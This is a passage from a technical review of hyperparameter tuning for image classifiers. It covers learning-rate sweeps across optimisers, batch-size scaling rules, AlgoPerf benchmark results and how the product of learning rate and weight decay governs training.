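| ViT-Tiny, AdamW | 0.0009: 56.42%; 0.001: 57.02%; 0.002: 54.92% | 0.001 |
| ViT-Base, AdamW | 0.0001: 57.05%; 0.0002: 57.98%; 0.0003: 52.10%; 0.0004: 42.58% | 0.0002 |
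| ViT-Tiny, Muon | 0.002: 63.65%; 0.003: 63.82%; 0.004: 63.83%; 0.005: 64.68%; 0.006: 64.15% | 0.005 |
| ViT-Base, Muon | 0.0008: 64.10%; 0.0009: 64.53%; 0.001: 63.69%; 0.002: 62.95% | 0.0008 to 0.0009 |

(The paper prints the first rate as 0.009, evidently a slip for 0.0009.)

For AdamW on the larger network, the accuracy curve has the shape that the quadratic predicts. Halving the best learning rate lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and doubling the rate lowers it by 15.4. The learning rates that keep accuracy within 0.5 points of the best span less than a factor of three, between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

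Muon's curves are flatter but also rougher. On ViT-Base, accuracy drops by 0.84 points when the rate rises 11%, from 0.0009 to 0.001, and by only another 0.74 points when the rate then doubles. A smooth curve is unlikely to have such a narrow peak, so most of the first drop is probably noise. Each rate has only one accuracy measurement, so differences of half a point are weak evidence of which rates are good. The 15-point drop for AdamW is too large to attribute to noise of this size.

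For convolutional networks, the survey reused each optimiser's best ViT-S learning rate on a ResNet-50 instead of running a new sweep. The ResNet-50 reached 75.9% with SGD, 76.3% with AdamW and 78.0% with Muon, a spread of 2.1 points compared with 13.9 on ViT-S. Testing one rate per optimiser cannot show how wide the range of good rates is, but the result suggests that SGD's large disadvantage on ViT-S has more to do with the transformer than with the tuning. Consistent with this, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found that features from convolutional networks transferred to new tasks better when the networks were trained with SGD than with Adam, and that the reverse was true for transformers.

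### What moves the best value

**Batch size.** The linear scaling rule multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, so 0.1 at a batch size of 256 becomes 0.4 at 1,024. If the weights barely move during four SGD steps on batches of 256, the four gradients are roughly what the network would have produced at its starting point. At a rate of 0.1, the total movement is 0.1 times the sum of those gradients, or 0.4 times their average. That average is roughly the gradient of a single batch of 1,024 at the starting point, so one step at 0.4 on that batch changes the weights by about the same amount as the four smaller steps.

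The argument for scaling the learning rate with the batch size fails once the steps are too long for the gradient to stay roughly constant, especially near the stability limit, which does not depend on the batch size. If a network trains stably at rates up to 1.6, the rule works up to a batch of 4,096 at most. Beyond that, a larger batch means fewer steps per epoch, and the steps can't be lengthened to compensate, so accuracy at a fixed number of epochs falls.

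Adam-type optimisers need a different rule because they divide by the typical size of the gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, quadrupling the batch halves that size, which doubles the step length at the same learning rate. Doubling the rate as well makes the step four times as long, in proportion to the batch. This gives a square-root rule, under which a learning rate of 0.001 at a batch of 256 becomes 0.002 at 1,024.

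Neither the linear nor the square-root scaling rule should be applied without checking. *Minibatch persistency* varied the batch size sixteenfold and found the same best learning rate at all three sizes tested. The linear rule predicted a sixteenfold change in the best rate and the square-root rule a fourfold change, either of which would have moved it at least one step on the grid. The paper used a language task and defined the best rate as the one that reached a target loss in the fewest steps, so the result may not carry over to image accuracy. Still, a tuner who changes the batch size should run a new sweep centred on the scaled rate.

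Under a steady gradient, momentum μ lengthens SGD's steps by a factor of 1/(1 − μ). Raising μ from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore doubles the steps, and the best learning rate should roughly halve. AdamW averages past gradients instead of summing them, so raising its momentum setting has no such effect. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) reports a grid search over learning rate and momentum for SGD on small image tasks, including handwritten digits and malaria cells. Different pairs of settings could give the best performance, but on the classification tasks most of the ten best networks used a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.016, so a change in one setting could not always be offset by changing the other.

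**Training length.** In the two-direction example above, 100 steps at a rate of 0.019 bring the loss to 0.011, and 1,000 steps at 0.002 bring it to 0.009. Progress along a flat direction depends on the product of the rate and the number of steps, so short training pushes the best rate up towards the limit and long training makes smaller rates competitive. This trade can fail in real networks. In Lewkowycz's CIFAR-100 result, five times as many steps did not make up for the small rate. In *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, going from 100 to 300 epochs added 9.4 points for SGD on ViT-S but only 2.6 for Muon. SGD was far from finished at 100 epochs, so the short schedule probably explains part of its large accuracy drop at small rates in the sweep.

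In *Zeta*, the best learning rate for both optimisers was about five times smaller for ViT-Base than for ViT-Tiny. AdamW's fell from 0.001 to 0.0002 and Muon's from 0.005 to 0.0009. With AdamW, a rate of 0.001 would be far above the point where ViT-Base's accuracy collapses.

Depth has a similar effect in convolutional networks. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) reports that the best rate for SGD without momentum falls as a power of the number of layers, with exponents between −1.33 and −1.66 on ImageNet. At these exponents, doubling the depth divides the best rate by 2.5 to 3.2. The runs lasted only one epoch, so the best rate for a full training run may follow a different power.

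At least for Adam, the usable learning rate also depends on the size of the filters, or kernels. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the fact that Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η per step, however small its gradient. The inputs to a filter are often mostly positive, and then all its weights tend to receive gradients of the same sign. In a k × k filter, k² weights move by about η in the same direction, which shifts the output by about k² times η times the average input. To keep that shift within what training tolerates, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/k².

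In a network that sharpens images, the largest usable learning rate fell roughly as 1/k², as predicted. Vision transformers are affected because their first layer, which turns 16-by-16-pixel patches into vectors, is a convolution with a large filter. In DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer, Adam moved the average weight of these filters 12.5 times as far as it would if that average were a single parameter, compared with a theoretical maximum of 16. When Ding and colleagues stored the filters in a form where the average is its own parameter, ViT-S gained 0.43 points on ImageNet and a ConvNeXt-T with large filters gained 0.79.

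### How much the optimiser changes the sensitivity

In the ViT-S sweep, the survey calls Muon the least sensitive optimiser because its accuracy stayed above 75% from 0.2 to 5 times its best learning rate. An optimiser can meet that criterion through a high peak as well as a flat curve. Measured from its own peak, Muon lost 2.3 points at a fifth of its best rate and 3.0 at five times that rate, while AdamW lost 3.1 and 5.1. Muon's curve is therefore flatter, but a fivefold error in the rate still lowers its accuracy considerably. Adan was flatter than either at low rates, losing only 0.6 points at a tenth of its best rate, but it failed completely at five times that rate. NAdamW, which is AdamW with a slightly different form of momentum, lost 0.3 points at a fivefold increase, where AdamW lost 5.1. Two such similar optimisers are unlikely to differ that much in general. The increased rate,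 0.005, was probably close to the highest workable rate for both, where small differences decide whether a run works.

SGD had the opposite pattern. Its accuracy was poor at small rates but still usable at ten times its best rate, where AdamW, NAdamW, Adan and Muon all collapsed. According to the survey, Adam-type methods collapse because they divide by very small numbers, which makes some steps extremely large. This seems doubtful as a general explanation, because a weight with a tiny gradient also has a tiny numerator m, so the ratio usually stays around 1 or below. Ding and colleagues give a more convincing explanation, which is that Adam's steps do not shrink when gradients shrink, and many weights move in the same direction at once.

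*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports accuracy averaged over five learning rates for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a batch size of 2,048. Muon averaged about 92%, AdamW 87.5% and momentum SGD 87%. These averages depend on each optimiser's best accuracy, how much its accuracy drops at other rates, and which five rates the experimenters picked for it. Huang's ResNet-18 averaged 94.7% with SGD at a single well-chosen rate, so the low SGD average does not mean that SGD cannot train this network well.

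AlgoPerf, a larger test of sensitivity, measures how fast a training algorithm brings a set of networks to fixed accuracy targets on fixed hardware. The networks include a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the benchmark's first competition. In one half of the competition, entrants supplied a range for each hyperparameter, the same for all tasks. The organisers drew five configurations from these ranges, kept the fastest, repeated the procedure five times with new seeds and took the median. An entry based on Shampoo, which like Muon treats weights as matrices, won by training 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW.

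In the other half, entrants could not tune for individual tasks. The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, replaces the decay schedule with a running average of the weights, which it uses as the final network. It was about 8% faster than the untuned baseline and the only entry to beat it.

The ResNet-50 was the hardest model to train to its target. In the tuned half, only one entry reached the target reliably. Three others, including the NAdamW baseline, reached it in at least one of the five repetitions and narrowly missed it in the rest. Each attempt had five configurations, and the target was close to the best these methods could do, so whether an entry passed depended on luck in the draw of settings and seeds.

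*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 entries in a new round, each with one fixed configuration for nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again and reached six of the nine targets, but it missed the target for ResNet-50. So a single configuration can work well across very different networks and still miss the target on an ordinary convolutional one.

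For four optimisers, 100 configurations were trained on every task. The learning rate was always among the two most important hyperparameters, and momentum was nearly as important. A configuration's speed score on each task was the time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target. A configuration counted as a failure if its average score over the nine tasks was 0.20 or less.

| Optimiser (number of hyperparameters tuned) | Score with the best settings for each task | Score with the best single configuration | Share kept | Failed configurations |
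|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (3) | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% | 70% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo (4) | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon (5) | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix (7) | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% | 85% |

DiLoCo runs AdamW in an inner loop and periodically applies a separate momentum update to the result. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. Muon has the highest best-case performance of the four optimizers, but loses more than half of it when a single configuration is used for all tasks. NAdamW has lower best-case performance but does slightly better than Muon with a single configuration.

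AlgoPerf and the survey tested different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the survey's finding that Muon is easy to tune. The survey varied only the learning rate, on one network, with everything else at sensible values. AlgoPerf varied up to seven settings together and required them to work for speech recognition and translation as well as for images. Its failure rates also depend on how wide a range the experimenters chose for each setting, and only two of its nine tasks are image classification. Someone tuning one image classifier with Muon is closer to the survey's situation and should expect a somewhat wider range of good learning rates than with AdamW. The 2026 benchmark is a reason not to copy a Muon learning rate from a different kind of task.

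Harder training problems may also narrow the interval. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes networks trained on images altered to fool them. SGD beat Muon on ImageNet, and the authors suspect that Muon is more sensitive to the learning rate, warm-up and weight decay at that scale. This is a guess, because they had little computing budget for tuning.

### The fractal boundary of divergence

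The quadratic has a single sharp limit, but the border between learning rates that converge and those that diverge can be far more complicated. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a small network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights on 272 random data points. He gave the two layers separate learning rates, trained the network at every point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of those rates, and coloured each point by whether the loss converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the border in about 50 steps, doubling the magnification at each step.

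The border kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale. The same happened with other activation functions, with small random batches, with a single training example, and when one axis of the grid was the mean of the initial weights. The fractal dimension measures how much of the plane a border fills, from 1 for a smooth curve to 2 for a border that fills the whole area. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the question to transformers that generate text, reports that Sohl-Dickstein's fractal dimensions ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 depending on the set-up.

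Sohl-Dickstein found fractal structure only at the border of the region where training converges, and reports none inside it. This need not make tuning hopeless, even though he notes that the best settings typically lie near the edge of instability. If the best learning rate is a factor of two below the border, it is still very far from it on the scale of these patterns, so a tiny change is unlikely to turn a good run into a failed one.

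His pictures also use fixed initial weights and data, so they show the outcome for one seed, whereas the accuracy surface averages over seeds. At a rate near the border, some seeds converge and others diverge, and the mean depends on the share that diverge. That share should rise fairly smoothly with the rate, because the fine detail of the border differs between seeds and averages out. His networks also lacked the normalisation layers, warm-up and decay that help practical classifiers tolerate large rates, so the border of a real classifier may look different.

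The border also matters because a few seeds can diverge near it. Suppose a classifier scores 76% when training succeeds, but 1% of seeds diverge at the chosen rate and score close to zero. These failures lower mean accuracy by about 0.76 points, which is several times σ. With three seeds, there is a 97% chance that none diverge, so a sweep can pick a rate that is a little too high.

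## Weight decay and other regularisation, tuned with the learning rate

A learning-rate sweep that holds weight decay fixed finds the best rate only for that weight decay. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD over a grid of both hyperparameters. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy rose from 75% without weight decay to 89% at a weight decay of 0.01, the strongest they tried. At a learning rate of 0.15, the same weight decay gave 87%, four points less than a weight decay of 0.0015. Someone who tuned weight decay at the lower learning rate and then kept it would conclude that 0.15 is too high, even though it is among the best rates on the grid when weight decay is weaker.

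### Why the product of the two matters

Take the weights w of one filter that feeds a normalisation layer. Doubling all of them leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the loss depends on the direction of w and not on its length |w|. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to w, because moving along w changes nothing. It also gets weaker as w gets longer, because a step of a given size turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one. If G is the length of the gradient at |w| = 1, then

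|∇L| = G/|w|

At each step of SGD without momentum, weight decay shortens w by the fraction ηλ, and the gradient step, at right angles to w, lengthens it. By Pythagoras,

|w_new|² = (1 − ηλ)²|w|² + η²G²/|w|²

A short w has a large gradient and grows, while a long w has a small gradient and shrinks. The length settles where the two effects balance. Leaving out the tiny term in η²λ², that happens when

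2ηλ|w|² = η²G²/|w|²

|w|⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

The angle through which one step turns w is roughly the length of the step divided by |w|. At the balance point it equals

ηG/|w|² = √(2ηλ)

The turn per step does not depend on G, and it depends on the learning rate and weight decay only through their product. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is √0.0001 = 0.01 radian, or about 0.6 degrees, and it is the same with η = 0.05 and λ = 0.001. The two settings give weights of different lengths (3.2 and 2.2 at G = 1), but the normalisation layer removes that difference.

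In a network made only of such weights, the learning rate η and weight decay λ can be traded off exactly. If η is multiplied by a positive number c, λ is divided by c, and the initial weights are made √c times as long, the gradient becomes √c times smaller. Each step is then √c times longer, and the shrinkage ηλ is unchanged. The new weights therefore point in the same direction as the old ones after every step, and the two networks give identical answers throughout training. If the initial weights are not rescaled, the match is only approximate until the effect of their length fades.

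Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. They treat G as roughly constant during training, which their measurements supported.

Without weight decay, nothing shortens the weights, so they grow throughout training. Once w is much longer than at the start, the same recursion gives |w|² ≈ ηG√(2t) after t steps, and w turns by about 1/√(2t) radians per step. The learning rate cancels out of the turn, so the tuner does not control how it shrinks, from 0.01 radian at step 5,000 to 0.0024 at step 90,000. This probably explains part of Lewkowycz's finding that a small constant learning rate reduced accuracy much less without weight decay.

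### Momentum and AdamW

In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) worked out the same balance for other optimisers, assuming that noise dominates the gradient. In the table, μ is SGD's momentum, β₁ is the corresponding AdamW setting, and C is the number of weights in w.

| Optimiser | Length at balance | Turn per step | Turn at ηλ = 0.00005 and μ or β₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
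| SGD without momentum | \|w\|⁴ = ηG²/(2λ) | √(2ηλ) | 0.0100 |
| SGD with momentum | \|w\|⁴ = ηG²/(2λ(1 − μ)) | √(2ηλ/(1 + μ)) | 0.0073 |
| AdamW | \|w\|² = ηC/(2λ) | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) | 0.0023 |

For a fixed momentum setting, only the product ηλ of the learning rate and weight decay matters in all three cases. When Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with momentum SGD at a constant learning rate, the weights of layers that feed a normalisation layer settled at the predicted rotation.

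With momentum, successive steps point in similar directions and add up, so learning is not as slow as the momentum row suggests. Over all the steps it influences, each gradient turns w by √(2ηλ/(1 − μ)), which is 0.032 radian in the example. SGD without momentum needs a product ηλ ten times larger to match that. AdamW averages gradients, so each one turns w by √(2ηλ) in total, as in plain SGD. Moving from SGD with momentum 0.9 to AdamW should therefore require ηλ to be about ten times larger for the same rate of turning.

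Results for Scion, a relative of Muon, also suggest comparing optimisers by their effective step size. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that Scion's best learning rate changed with the momentum setting, but the best value of the learning rate times √((2 − α)/α) stayed within a factor of two. Here α is the share of the newest gradient in the running average.

Two versions of AdamW are in use, and they need different values of λ. PyTorch's version shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step. The original shrinks them by λ times the schedule multiplier, without η, so λ alone determines how far the weights rotate per step. Kosson and colleagues point out that this explains why η and λ could be tuned almost independently in the original AdamW experiments. PyTorch users can get the same benefit by searching over η and the product ηλ, then dividing by η to get λ.

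Older code sometimes adds λw to the gradient before Adam divides by the gradient's typical size. How fast a layer's weights turn then depends on the size of its gradient, which differs between layers. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kosson and colleagues found that the layers' rates of turning differed by a factor of about 30 under this older method but were similar under AdamW. The older method's best accuracy was about 0.5 points lower than AdamW's.

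They also tested directly whether turning explains the benefit of weight decay. They removed weight decay from AdamW, held the length of each weight vector fixed, and set the average turn per step to the value in the table.

| Network and data | AdamW | Weight decay set to 0 | Turn controlled directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, batch 128 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, batch 2,048 | 91.5% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
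| DeiT-Tiny (a small vision transformer), ImageNet | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |

With light tuning, the results in the last column reached 92.2% for the large-batch ResNet-20 and 72.5% for DeiT-Tiny. Controlling the turn therefore recovered essentially all the benefit of weight decay. That benefit is probably smaller than the column without weight decay suggests, because those runs kept the learning rate that suited AdamW with weight decay.

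### The ridge in measured accuracy

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes) and found the lowest test error along a contour where ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, was roughly constant. If accuracy depended only on ηλ, the best settings would form such a contour, which is a diagonal ridge from high η and low λ to low η and high λ on a plot of log η against log λ. They used nine learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.25 and ten weight decays from 0 to 0.02, without momentum or data augmentation.

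They put the best product at about 0.005 and say that error rises again at larger products. This estimate is doubtful because the largest product on their grid is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, so no run could have shown that rise.

Their CIFAR-10 grid gives the accuracies that form the ridge. The runs lasted 100 epochs, and the accuracies, rounded to whole percentage points, are for a running average of the weights.

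| Product ηλ | Learning rate and weight decay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 and 0.01; 0.01 and 0.001 | 66%; 79% |
| 0.000025 | 0.005 and 0.005; 0.01 and 0.0025; 0.025 and 0.001; 0.05 and 0.0005 | 80%; 80%; 81%; 84% |
| 0.00005 | 0.005 and 0.01; 0.01 and 0.005; 0.05 and 0.001; 0.1 and 0.0005 | 85%; 84%; 87%; 87% |
| 0.00025 | 0.025 and 0.01; 0.05 and 0.005; 0.1 and 0.0025 | 90%; 90%; 90% |
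| 0.00075 | 0.1 and 0.0075; 0.15 and 0.005 | 91%; 91% |
| 0.0015 | 0.15 and 0.01 | 87% |

Ten settings on the grid have a product of learning rate and weight decay between 0.00025 and 0.001, and all of them scored between 89% and 92%. Among these ten, the learning rate varies by a factor of six and weight decay by a factor of four. Scores in neighbouring cells of the full grid differ by a point or two for no visible reason, so the grid is too noisy to rank these ten settings. When the product is small, the larger learning rate usually scores higher, so the ridge describes those results less well.

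A common choice for SGD with momentum 0.9 is η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. The product ηλ is 0.00005, which by the momentum correction is equivalent to 0.0005 without momentum. That is in the middle of the good range in this table, which is some evidence that the correction works.

Another experiment supports the claim that only the product of learning rate and weight decay matters in the long run. Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, modified so that the length of its weights did not affect its output. They trained five copies with different random schedules of learning rate and weight decay for 500 epochs, then switched all five to the same settings. The copies converged to similar accuracy and weight length. After a final cut in the learning rate and the removal of weight decay at epoch 1,000, they all reached about 95% accuracy.

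On MNIST, three schedules reached the same product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ): one kept both constant, one lowered the learning rate and one lowered the weight decay. Once the products matched, the schedules' errors, averaged over 500 runs each, were almost the same.

Newer evidence comes mainly from language models. In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-type text models with AdamW and tested whether the best learning rate for a narrow network can be converted into the best rate for a wide one. The usual recipe divides the learning rate by the factor by which the network widens. It worked well when they multiplied weight decay by the same factor, which keeps the product ηλ constant, and poorly when they kept weight decay fixed.

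Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, also used LLaMA-type models and found the near-optimal pairs of learning rate and weight decay along a diagonal. Their rule for wider networks differs, raising weight decay only by the square root of the widening factor, so the product of learning rate and weight decay halves when the network becomes four times as wide. Someone who widens an image classifier should sweep the product again rather than rely on either rule.

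The two explanations of the ridge differ on why the product matters. In Li and colleagues' account, weight decay controls how fast the weights change direction, and normalisation is essential. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay stops the training loss from falling to zero, which keeps the random variation between batches large. In their view, this noise then steers training towards networks whose outputs react less to small changes in the weights.

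In support of this account, runs at small and large learning rates with the same weight decay ended with the same weight length and training loss but different test errors, so weight decay cannot work simply by keeping weights small. A version of the VGG network without normalisation also showed the stabilised loss, though it was trained at only two learning rates, too few to reveal a ridge. The two accounts can both be true, because faster turning of the weights also makes training noisier.

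### Where the trade breaks down

The argument may not hold in short runs, because it applies only after the weights reach their balance length. Li and colleagues derived that, for SGD without momentum, the gap between |w|⁴ and its balance value shrinks in proportion to e^(−4ηλt). At ηλ = 0.00005, the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 5,000 steps, or about 11 epochs of 450 steps, so 5% of it is left after 33 epochs. Momentum of 0.9 makes this about ten times faster.

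AdamW can approach equilibrium much more slowly. The gap in |w|² shrinks as e^(−2ηλt). With PyTorch's defaults of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, it takes 50,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, which is more than half of a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run. Weight decay then has little effect for most of training, and the learning rate almost alone determines how far the weights turn at each step. On the map of η and λ, the ridge of good settings bends until it runs parallel to the weight-decay axis.

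Li and colleagues tested the timing with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Once training had reached balance, they cut the learning rate (η) tenfold and raised weight decay (λ) tenfold, which keeps ηλ the same but disturbs the balance. The number of steps the network took to recover was close to proportional to 1/(ηλ).

This timing may also explain why Lewkowycz's fivefold longer training did not make up for a small learning rate. Li and colleagues started a ResNet at 0.001, a hundredth of its usual rate, and matched the usual accuracy, but they waited 5,000 epochs before cutting the rate again. If making the product of learning rate and weight decay a hundred times smaller means training needs a hundred times as many steps, a fivefold extension is far too short.

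Li and colleagues also found that a network held at balance with a smaller product did better after the final learning rate cut. The best product therefore falls as training gets longer, so a value tuned on short runs will tend to be too large for a long one.

Networks also contain biases and gains, single numbers that shift or scale a layer's output. Good practice is to leave them out of weight decay, and their steps depend on the learning rate η alone. Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with AdamW, varying η while holding its product with the weight decay λ at 0.0005. This moved them along the ridge where accuracy was supposed to stay the same. When they directly controlled how far the weights turned at each step, accuracy fell at both ends. At very small η it was about 91.1%, the same as with biases and gains frozen, and at very large η these parameters changed too fast. The ordinary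 optimiser showed a similar pattern. Accuracy is therefore highest on only part of the ridge, and a tuner still has to search along it, though in larger steps than across it.

In layers without normalisation after them, the gradient is not perpendicular to the weights w. Its component along w acts like extra weight decay, positive or negative, and shifts the balance. In the ResNet-50 measurements, the final layer, which has no normalisation after it, turned more slowly than the others. Transformers only partly satisfy the assumption of a perpendicular gradient, but Kosson and colleagues found that a text transformer's weights often turned by close to the predicted amount.

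When the learning rate drops tenfold, the angle the weights turn through at each step also drops tenfold at first, because the weights still have their old length. The weights then shrink to their new balance length, and the angle grows until it is only √10, or about 3.2, times smaller than before the cut. Li and colleagues use this to explain why test error often creeps up again some time after a cut, and why it helps to stop training soon after the last one.

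Under a cosine schedule, the length of the weights adjusts too slowly near the end of training to stay at the balance between gradient updates and weight decay. With an initial learning rate η of 0.1, weight decay λ of 0.0005 and momentum 0.9, the distance from that balance shrinks by a factor of e about every epoch at the start of a 200-epoch run. By epoch 180 the learning rate has fallen to about 0.0025, and the same reduction would take 45 epochs, with only 20 left. The length is then practically fixed, so the angle the weights turn through at each step depends on η and hardly at all on λ.

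The best peak learning rate at a given weight decay also depends on the schedule. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) compares a cosine schedule with one that stays constant after warm-up and falls only near the end. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at λ = 0.0001, the best peak was about twice as high under cosine as under the other schedule. A cosine schedule averages half its peak, so the average learning rates, and the average products ηλ, were roughly the same. Someone who changes schedule can use that average to choose the centre of the next sweep.

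### When regularisation acts

Since λ has so little influence late in training, it should be possible to switch weight decay off before the end. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested this in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, using a ResNet-18 and an all-convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 200 epochs with momentum SGD, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowering it by 3% per epoch.

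In the first experiment, weight decay or data augmentation was used up to a certain epoch and then dropped. Dropping either after about epoch 100 had no measurable effect on final accuracy. For the all-convolutional network, dropping either as early as epoch 75 sometimes even helped.

In the second experiment, they started training without the regulariser and switched it on later. When weight decay began at epoch 50 instead of at the start, test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 7%, about as bad as with no weight decay. A third experiment used each regulariser only for a window of 50 epochs. Using weight decay only in an early window worked almost as well as using it for the whole run. For augmentation, the position of the window made little difference.

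Golatkar and colleagues conclude that regularisation steers the early part of training towards regions with many good solutions, and that its effect on the final loss matters little. The networks were not simply stuck after the change, since the length of the weight vector shifted noticeably. The pattern also held with a learning rate that fell in steps, and in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the statistics of the current batch.

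That seems to contradict the experiment in which Li and colleagues gave networks five different histories and ended with the same accuracy, but the two studies used different learning-rate schedules. Li and colleagues kept the rate high for hundreds of epochs after the switch, whereas Golatkar and colleagues had reduced it to 22% of its starting value by epoch 50 and to 5% by epoch 100. Both results make sense if weight decay helps mainly while the learning rate is large, as the conjecture of D'Angelo and colleagues implies. The critical period would then be largely a result of the learning-rate schedule. Golatkar and colleagues could not check this with a constant learning rate because networks trained that way did not converge.

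λ therefore needs to be right in the high-learning-rate part of the run. A separate weight decay schedule adds at least one more hyperparameter and is unlikely to improve results enough to justify the extra tuning.

### How much regularisation in total

Weight decay, augmentation, label smoothing and dropout all make it harder for the network to fit its training images exactly, so a network that already has trouble fitting them won't benefit from more of any of these. In *Twin*, Brigato and Mougiakakou (2024) use this to choose the learning rate η and weight decay λ without validation images. They train a network at each setting in a grid. If any settings exceed 99% training accuracy, they choose the one among those with the smallest weight norm. Otherwise, they choose the setting with the lowest training loss.

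The reasoning is that, in a network that cannot fit its training data, the test loss falls along with the training loss. Once a network fits the data, further training mostly makes the weights longer, and longer weights tend to go with worse test loss. Over 37 combinations of dataset and network, the setting the rule chose had a test accuracy on average 1.28 points below that of the best setting on the grid. That gap is several times the run-to-run noise on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the rule gets close to the best setting but does not find it. The rule is most useful when there are too few images to hold any out.

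The grids also had sharp, staircase-like boundaries between settings that trained well and those that did not, for example with a ResNet-50 on photographs of bird species. The settings tried in a coarse search can therefore fall on either side of a boundary.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 5 million steps on between 10,000 and 5 million CIFAR-like images, so the network saw each image from 500 times down to once. Weight decay lowered test error at both extremes. With few images, it helped even though the network still fitted every training image. When each image appeared only once, the network could not overfit, and weight decay helped slightly by speeding up training. Smaller datasets and more epochs usually call for more regularisation in total, because both give the network more chance to fit accidental features.

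Dropping augmentation lowered the accuracy of Jordan's CIFAR-10 recipe by about 7 points, and Golatkar and colleagues found augmentation more effective than weight decay at the end of training.

Stronger augmentation acts like additional data, so it should lower the best values of the other regularisers. λ therefore needs a new sweep whenever the augmentation changes. If a comparison gives two methods the same weight decay, tuned under weak augmentation, and only one of them uses strong augmentation, that method gets too much regularisation.

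**Label smoothing.** Ordinary training asks for probability 1 on the correct class. A network can only approach that by making the score of the correct class ever larger than the others, so the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. Label smoothing with strength ε spreads a share ε of the target evenly over all K classes. The loss then has its minimum at a finite gap between the correct score and the rest,

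gap = ln( (1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K) )

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by 4.5 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and by 9.1 on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The same ε therefore limits the scores much more tightly when there are few classes. Weight decay also limits how far the scores can grow, so the best λ is likely to be somewhat lower when label smoothing is on, though this argument doesn't give the size of the change.

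Adding weight decay can shrink the gain from a new loss function. *Planning to Learn* replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a new one and tests it on ImageNet. Under cosine decay, the new loss gained about 0.6 points on all three networks tested, but only 0.2 once weight decay was added. Testing it only without weight decay would therefore have given a gain three times as large as in a more normal recipe.

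**Dropout.** Most recipes use one dropout rate for all layers. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) analyses where in the network a fixed total amount of dropout helps most. The theory follows two copies of the same image through a very wide network with random weights. Different dropout masks make the copies' representations diverge, which limits how deep into the network information about the input can travel.

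In plain networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the usable depth varies as the dropout rate to the power −1/3 when the rate is small. With smooth activations the power is −1/2. Doubling a small dropout rate thus shortens the usable depth by about 21% for ReLU and 29% for smooth activations. Deep plain networks should therefore tolerate less dropout than shallow ones, although the shortcuts in ResNets and transformers change how signals travel through the layers.

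An early dropout mask disturbs every layer after it, so Fernandez Sarmiento recommends concentrating dropout near the input. Experiments on images, speech and financial data showed the most consistent gains in fully connected networks and smaller gains in transformers. When tuning a vision transformer, the position of dropout therefore matters less than the learning rate η and weight decay λ.

Stochastic depth skips whole residual blocks at random during training, and its standard form skips later blocks more often than early ones. Fernandez Sarmiento recommends the opposite pattern for dropout. However, the two methods remove different things, since a skipped block still passes its input along the shortcut. The theory for dropout therefore does not show that the usual stochastic-depth schedule is wrong.

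Because these settings interact, it makes sense to fix the training length and augmentation first, since they have the largest effect, and then search η and ηλ together. A small version of that search is worth repeating after adding label smoothing, dropout or stochastic depth. Tuning each regulariser separately on an unregularised recipe and then combining the best settings will usually give too much regularisation.

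### Small datasets

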